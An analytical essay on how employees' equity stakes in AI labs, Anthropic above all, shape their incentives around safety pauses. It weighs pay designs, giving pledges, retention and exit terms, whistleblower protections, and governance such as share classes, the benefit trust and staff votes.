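If the employee in the example pledged to give away 80% of her equity, as Anthropic's founders have, she would keep $2 million of her $10 million, and waiting would cost her $300,000 instead of $1.5 million. The pledge alone would leave her threshold at 15%, because it would reduce her loss from a disaster by the same proportion. But if she would pay $10 million to avoid having helped cause the disaster, the pledge would lower her threshold from 7.5% to 2.5%.

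That calculation assumes that she doesn't care how much she gives. If she values a donated dollar as highly as one she keeps, her threshold returns to 7.5%, as if she had made no pledge. Generous people are the most likely both to make such a pledge and to care how much they give. A delay that took 15% off Anthropic's offer price would cut the founders' $112 billion in pledges by $16.8 billion. A founder who believed that the money would save many lives could feel a moral duty to avoid the delay.

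The founders would also keep a great deal. One with $19.9 billion in shares would have about $4 billion after giving away 80%, and a 15% fall in the share price would still cost that founder about $600 million. Giving the shares away would not reduce the founders' control either, which removes at least one reason to postpone the gifts. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder who keeps just 2% of the shares held at the listing can still help direct the controlling vote.

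The founders may never carry out their pledges in full. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing, but nobody could sue to enforce it.

Anthropic's donation matching gives its staff a further motive to raise the share price. About half of them take part in the programme, in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares therefore directs $4 million to good causes. If the share price falls by 15%, those causes lose $600,000, compared with $150,000 without the match.

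The company has also put 5% of its shares into a charitable body called the Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50%, and that the next addition is due at about $124.50 a share. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the staff pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. Canelakes calculated that they were worth about $144 billion a few days later, at $87.64. Anyone at Anthropic who cares about the causes this money supports now has an unselfish reason to want the company to grow faster.

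A founder could avoid most of this by giving shares irrevocably to an independent foundation that sold them as soon as the lock-up allowed. After the sale, changes in the share price would not affect the foundation's wealth, and would affect the founder's only through any shares the founder kept. The arrangement works because the foundation gives up any future growth, but this also makes it unattractive to a donor who expects the price to rise.

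The table applies each design to the employee with $10 million in shares. She cares only about money, except in the last row, where she would pay $10 million to avoid the guilt.

| Design | Highest risk at which she gains from release | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cash salary and no shares | She gains nothing at any risk | Colleagues who hold shares may ignore her; earlier grants still tie her to the share price |
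| Clawback of $5 million from shares she has sold | 7.5%, down from 15% | Harm appears too late; managers judge their own decisions |
| Fixed claim of $10 million | 7.5%, down from 15% | Growth in her shares outweighs it; she has a reason to hide harm |
| Cap of $9 million on her gains | 5.6%, down from 15% | A high cap has no effect; investors and staff press the lab to remove it |
| Safety bonus of $1 million | 13.6%, down from 15% | Too small; staff improve the measure or stop reporting |
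| Pledge to give away 80% | 2.5%, down from 7.5%, if she is indifferent to the sum she gives | She can withdraw it; she may want growth for the sake of the gift |

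## Terms that protect staff who object, leave or pause

Changing how staff are paid would help little if a lab's best researchers joined a competitor a week after it ordered a pause. The post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* recommends that labs prepare for this by securing the pay and work of capabilities researchers in advance, since they are most able to resist a pause.

It suggests warning staff early. Employees could use an internal prediction market to bet on the chance of a pause, and the lab could issue a notice if one looked likely within a year. The lab would also keep an up-to-date plan for who would do what, and offer paid time off, for several years if necessary, to people unhappy with the change. One reader thought it more important to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value when work on capabilities stops. Another suggested buying back the shares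 that employees already hold.

A third reader proposed giving each employee a "pause role", a project or team to join if the lab pauses. This may be easier than it sounds. Another reader replied that software companies often move whole teams at short notice, and that the people who run servers or clean data would keep doing much the same work. Only the researchers would need new projects, and good researchers probably have safety ideas already. A lab with a large safety programme could find work for them more easily than one with only a few safety staff.

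Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models' power grew faster than the company could build safeguards. The company was then worth about $4 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, so a 15% fall in its value would have cost shareholders $600 million. At the 2026 offer price, a 15% fall would have cost them roughly $210 billion. Anthropic had removed the hard pause from its policy by then, but any lab that makes such a promise while it is small should expect its staff to have far more money at stake if it later has to pause.

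### What it would cost to keep people

Suppose a lab pauses for six months and wants to keep 300 capabilities researchers. Each researcher earns $2 million a year and holds $10 million in vested shares and $4 million in unvested shares. The pause lowers the share price by 15%. The table shows the cost of four promises the lab could make, based on these invented figures.

| Promise | Calculation | Cost |
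|---|---|---|
| Make up the fall in unvested shares | 300 × 15% × $4 million | $180 million |
| Make up the fall in all their shares | 300 × 15% × $14 million | $630 million |
| A year's paid leave for a third of them | 100 × $2 million | $200 million |
| Match a rival that offers each of them $4 million more | 300 × $4 million | $1.2 billion |

The first promise retains the most staff for the money. A researcher keeps her vested shares whether she stays or leaves, so compensating her for a fall in their value gives her no reason to stay, though it might make her less hostile to the pause. The paid leave costs less than it appears to, because the lab would have paid most of these people anyway.

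Compensating every employee for a fall in the share price would be expensive for any lab. A 15% fall from the offer price would have cost Anthropic's employees about $35 billion. That is 30% of the $117 billion the company expects to keep from its listing and a private share sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The lab would therefore have to choose whom to protect, and the people it left out might resent both the choice and the pause.

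Somebody also has to declare that a pause has begun. If managers decide, they could call an ordinary product delay a pause to protect their team's pay, or avoid calling a real pause one when the guarantee would be expensive. A formal resolution by the board or its safety committee would be harder to manipulate. Measuring the loss from a pause is more difficult, because share prices fall for many reasons. Anthropic's fell 9% on its second day of trading, though there was no pause in its work.

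### When a rival offers more

In the earlier example, a researcher would receive $2 million over the next year by staying and keep $4 million in unvested shares, while a rival offered $6 million. A 15% fall in the share price would reduce the value of staying to $5.4 million, so she would gain $600,000 by leaving. The first promise in the table would close that gap.

The rival can raise its offer, and it may have good reason to, since she knows how to build the model that her own lab considers too dangerous to continue. If the rival wants only 20 people and pays each $4 million more, it spends $80 million. The paused lab doesn't know which 20 the rival wants, so it would need $1.2 billion to match the offer for all 300. It could instead match offers as they arrive, but staff would soon learn to seek them out.

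One reader of the post considered the plan defeatist. He argued that a lab that pauses gives up its lead and then spends its reserves on paying people not to work on capabilities. Skilled researchers are scarce only until tens of thousands of others learn the work, and AI may eventually replace them. This objection is strong against a pause that lasts for years but weaker against one of a few months, because newcomers could not learn in that time what a departing researcher knows about a particular model.

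The paused lab can also compete for researchers by offering computing power, since they change jobs partly to get it. Halting a large training run frees a great deal of computing power, which the lab could promise to researchers who move to safety projects. It would need to make the promise before the pause, since other teams will want the capacity too. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, other models took up most of the freed computing power within a week.

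The post recommends pause commitments between companies because a rival that has also stopped has less reason to bid for a paused lab's staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus indicates that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. An agreement to pause together would make retention much cheaper, but a lab might still need to stop work on a single model after a bad test result while its competitors carried on.

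### Keeping what one has earned

The simplest protection for someone who leaves is a contract under which the lab cannot cancel vested equity or buy it back below the market price. OpenAI promised something similar in 2024 after the dispute over its exit contracts, but a term in the original grant would be harder to withdraw than a letter to former staff. The rule would apply equally to whistleblowers and everyone else who leaves, so nobody would have to certify why an employee left.

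An employee could abuse the rule by stealing trade secrets and keeping her shares, but the lab could still sue her for damages. If the contract makes an exception for serious misconduct, a court or an independent arbitrator should decide whether it applies, because managers who can cancel shares for "misconduct" can use the same clause to threaten a critic. The rule also conflicts with the safety clawbacks described earlier, which put vested pay at risk. A lab that wanted both would have to limit clawback to harms named in advance and exclude anything the employee had said about the company.

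Former staff of an unlisted lab also need equal access to share sales. The lab could set the same limit for everyone and cut all orders by the same percentage when investors want fewer shares than people offer. In OpenAI's December 2024 sale, SoftBank wanted 80% of the eligible stock, so under this rule current and former staff could each have sold 80% of their eligible shares.

This rule doesn't require anyone to judge a leaver's motives either. A lab could get around it by setting a minimum period of service that excludes recent leavers, or by holding no sales while a prominent critic still owns shares. The second is unlikely because it would also hurt current staff. Former employees at a competitor should not see the lab's confidential figures, so an outside agent could handle their sales separately, at the same price and with the same limit.

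### Paying for a resignation over safety

Neither rule helps with unvested shares, which are usually the larger loss for someone who has recently joined. The researcher whose $1 million grant rose fivefold would forfeit $3.75 million by leaving after one year. If the lab let another year's worth of shares vest when she resigned over safety, she would forfeit $2.5 million instead. Cash severance pay would have the same effect.

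The reason for leaving matters here, but almost anyone at a frontier lab could name a safety concern. Someone who planned to join a rival for more money might raise one shortly before resigning. Her managers can't judge her claim, because they made the decision she objects to. An outside arbitrator could, but would struggle to decide whether a model was too dangerous. It would be easier to check whether she had raised a specific objection in writing and whether the lab had gone ahead anyway. That test would encourage staff to object before they leave, although some would file a complaint just to qualify.

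Such a test would miss the best-known resignations. Jacob Coxon objected to the race between labs, and David Robinson objected to OpenAI's whole approach to releases, so neither complaint concerned a single decision that an arbitrator could look up. A looser test would include them, but also nearly everyone else.

A lab could avoid the problem by paying anyone who leaves the industry. Suppose it has 1,000 technical staff and 100 leave each year, of whom 25 retire or go to universities, regulators or charities. Giving those 25 another year's vesting, worth $1.25 million each, would cost about $31 million. If staff earn an average of $2 million a year, that is less than 2% of the lab's pay bill. People who go to a rival would get nothing extra, but the rival can replace what they forfeit.

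Easier terms would probably lead more people to leave. Jochem and colleagues found that voluntary departures among chief executives roughly quadrupled when companies let their options vest early. If departures in the example rose fourfold, it would cost the lab $125 million, and the lab would lose the work of 75 more people. The condition might also be unenforceable in California, where courts have refused to let employers cancel a pension because a former employee joined a competitor.

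Managers could also abuse the payments. Companies commonly offer severance in exchange for a promise not to criticise them, and a safety payment on those terms would silence the people whose warnings matter most. The contract should therefore forbid this condition. Even then, a lab might gladly pay a troublesome safety team to leave, and the remaining staff would have fewer colleagues willing to object.

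### Paid leave before joining a rival

Paid leave between jobs can slow the spread of dangerous know-how while still giving a researcher an income. DeepMind uses garden leave for commercial reasons, and a version designed for safety would differ in three ways. It would apply only to moves to other frontier labs, so a researcher could join a regulator the day after she left the lab. Her shares would keep vesting during the leave. The lab would also have to show that her knowledge was dangerous, not just valuable.

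The last condition needs an outside judge because a lab can describe almost any training method as dangerous. A panel that already reviews the lab's safety tests could decide in a few days whether her work falls into a restricted category. Without that check, the lab could use the restriction as an ordinary non-compete. Even with the check, the restriction would weaken her threat to join a competitor, so the case for leave is strongest during a pause, when such a move could do the most harm.

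In California, the safest form would probably be voluntary. The lab could keep a researcher on the payroll for up to a year while she decided what to do, and she could resign at any time. A researcher with a large offer from a rival would leave anyway, but one who was unhappy with the pause and had no firm plans might take the year.

### Protection for those who stay

Better exit terms don't help a tester who wants to report a problem and keep her job. The closest evidence on protecting such staff comes from American workplaces. Most US employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, but courts in many states began to make exceptions in the later twentieth century. One exception protects workers dismissed for doing something that public policy encourages, such as reporting a hazard or refusing to break the law.

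In *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Matthew Johnson, Daniel Schwab and Patrick Koval studied states that adopted such exceptions at different times. They compared the change in workplace injuries after a state adopted one with the change in states whose law had stayed the same, and found that the protection made workplaces safer. This is much more convincing than simply comparing states with and without the protection, because those states also differ in their industries and politics. The main remaining worry is that a state's courts may have changed the law when other conditions there were improving too.

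The result supports the idea that objecting works better when employers can't easily punish staff for it. The same protection would probably achieve less at an AI lab, because a factory worker can see an unguarded machine that might injure her, while a tester at a lab may have only an ambiguous result about a danger to strangers. But the protection may also matter more at a lab, since dismissal can cost a tester millions of dollars in unvested shares as well as her salary.

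Whistleblower laws cover only some of these staff and some of these dangers, so a lab could add protection by contract. For example, if it dismissed someone within a year of her raising a safety concern, her shares could keep vesting until an independent arbitrator ruled. For the researcher with the $5 million grant, that would cost the lab about $312,000 a quarter. If OpenAI's contracts had included this term, the three safety staff it dismissed in October 2026 would have kept vesting shares while an arbitrator examined the evidence.

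An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a weak complaint to gain a few more months of vesting. The arbitrator could limit this by ending the payments early when a complaint is plainly baseless. The lab could still remove her access to its systems immediately, as it may need to if it suspects a leak.

### Votes that carry no money

A formal staff vote can also protect objectors by letting employees block a decision without threatening to resign. In an ordinary company, votes come with shares, so the largest shareholders have the most influence. If 600 of Anthropic's employees each own more than $100 million of stock, as one estimate suggests, they hold at least a quarter of the staff's combined stake. If each employee had one vote, those 600 would have about 11% of the votes.

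Anthropic separated voting rights from financial rights when it listed its shares. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes five classes of stock, three of which carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, staff and founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
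| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

The founders' single Class F share decides most shareholder votes, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. If most founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the number of founders in their company has stayed below three for 90 days. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), the filing justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

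The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and shareholders fill the other three, but the trust's influence depends on using that power. On 7 October, before the listing, one of the trust's seats was empty, which left each side with three directors. Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. To stop a release, they would have to choose directors willing to stop it.

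Employees' Class E shares carry votes on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Staff therefore have no general right to vote on whether to release a model or pause a training run. A researcher who objects to either still has to persuade her managers or threaten to leave.

### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Mowshowitz answers that the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders already win ordinary votes alone, so on his reading changing the trust's position must separately require the employees' consent. Class E would then be a check on the founders as well as a possible means of overruling the trust.

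Anthropic has always allowed for some way to bypass the trustees. In 2023, John Morley and his co-authors explained the design and called stockholders' power to amend the trust "a kind of failsafe". *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing how large a majority it required and who controlled the votes. In late 2025, amending the trust required 85% of the voting stock, or separate large majorities of the founders' shares and two groups of investors' shares. By October 2026, loops could find no such clause in the company's charter and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

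The size of the required majority could matter more than the principle of requiring employees' support. If the founders needed more than half of 5,300 employees, 2,650 opponents could protect the trust, but if they needed 85%, 796 would be enough. Four of the seven founders could decide how to use the Class F share. Mowshowitz's summary gives no threshold for the employees' vote, and it doesn't distinguish between reversing one of the trust's choices and ending its power for good.

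A check on the trust has some merit. According to Zinner, trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms. If they became complacent or fell under outside influence, nobody else could easily replace them. They also know less about AI than the staff do. The four serving at the time of the listing were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

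Employees might therefore defend the mission better than the trustees would. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust to speed up development, staff could refuse without resigning or losing shares. A secret ballot would also spare them the pressure that some OpenAI employees felt in 2023, when colleagues and managers could see who had signed the letter.

The opposite case, in which staff vote against a pause, is at least as plausible. Suppose the trust's directors order a six-month pause, the share price falls by 15%, and the founders ask the staff to help overrule the trust. Class E shares have no monetary value, but the staff voting them also own ordinary shares, and the pause has cost them an average of $6.6 million each. Anthropic's staff could defeat their board by voting, without risking their jobs, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to quit to defeat theirs.

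Money may influence such a vote less than the size of these sums suggests. If an employee's ballot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result, voting for the pause costs her $6,600 on average, but she is certain to feel uncomfortable if she votes for something she considers reckless. This is the free-rider problem again, but here it favors caution, because each voter can follow her conscience at a small expected cost. It does not help if owning shares has already led her to believe that the danger is small.

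A lab that wanted staff to protect its guardian trust but not be able to remove it could let them block changes to the trust but not help make them. Abolishing the trust would then require the consent of the founders, the employees and the trustees. The drawback is that nobody could correct a trust that had gone badly wrong, so the lab might allow an appeal to a court or to an outside body that holds no shares in the lab.

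Who can vote also matters. If only current employees can vote, people who resign in protest lose their say, and managers can change the result over time by deciding whom to hire and dismiss. Zeki estimated that the number of researchers and engineers at Anthropic was growing by 152% a year. At that rate, about 60% of them would have joined within the past year. Anthropic could limit the vote to people with at least two years' service, but those people own most of the shares that have risen most in value.
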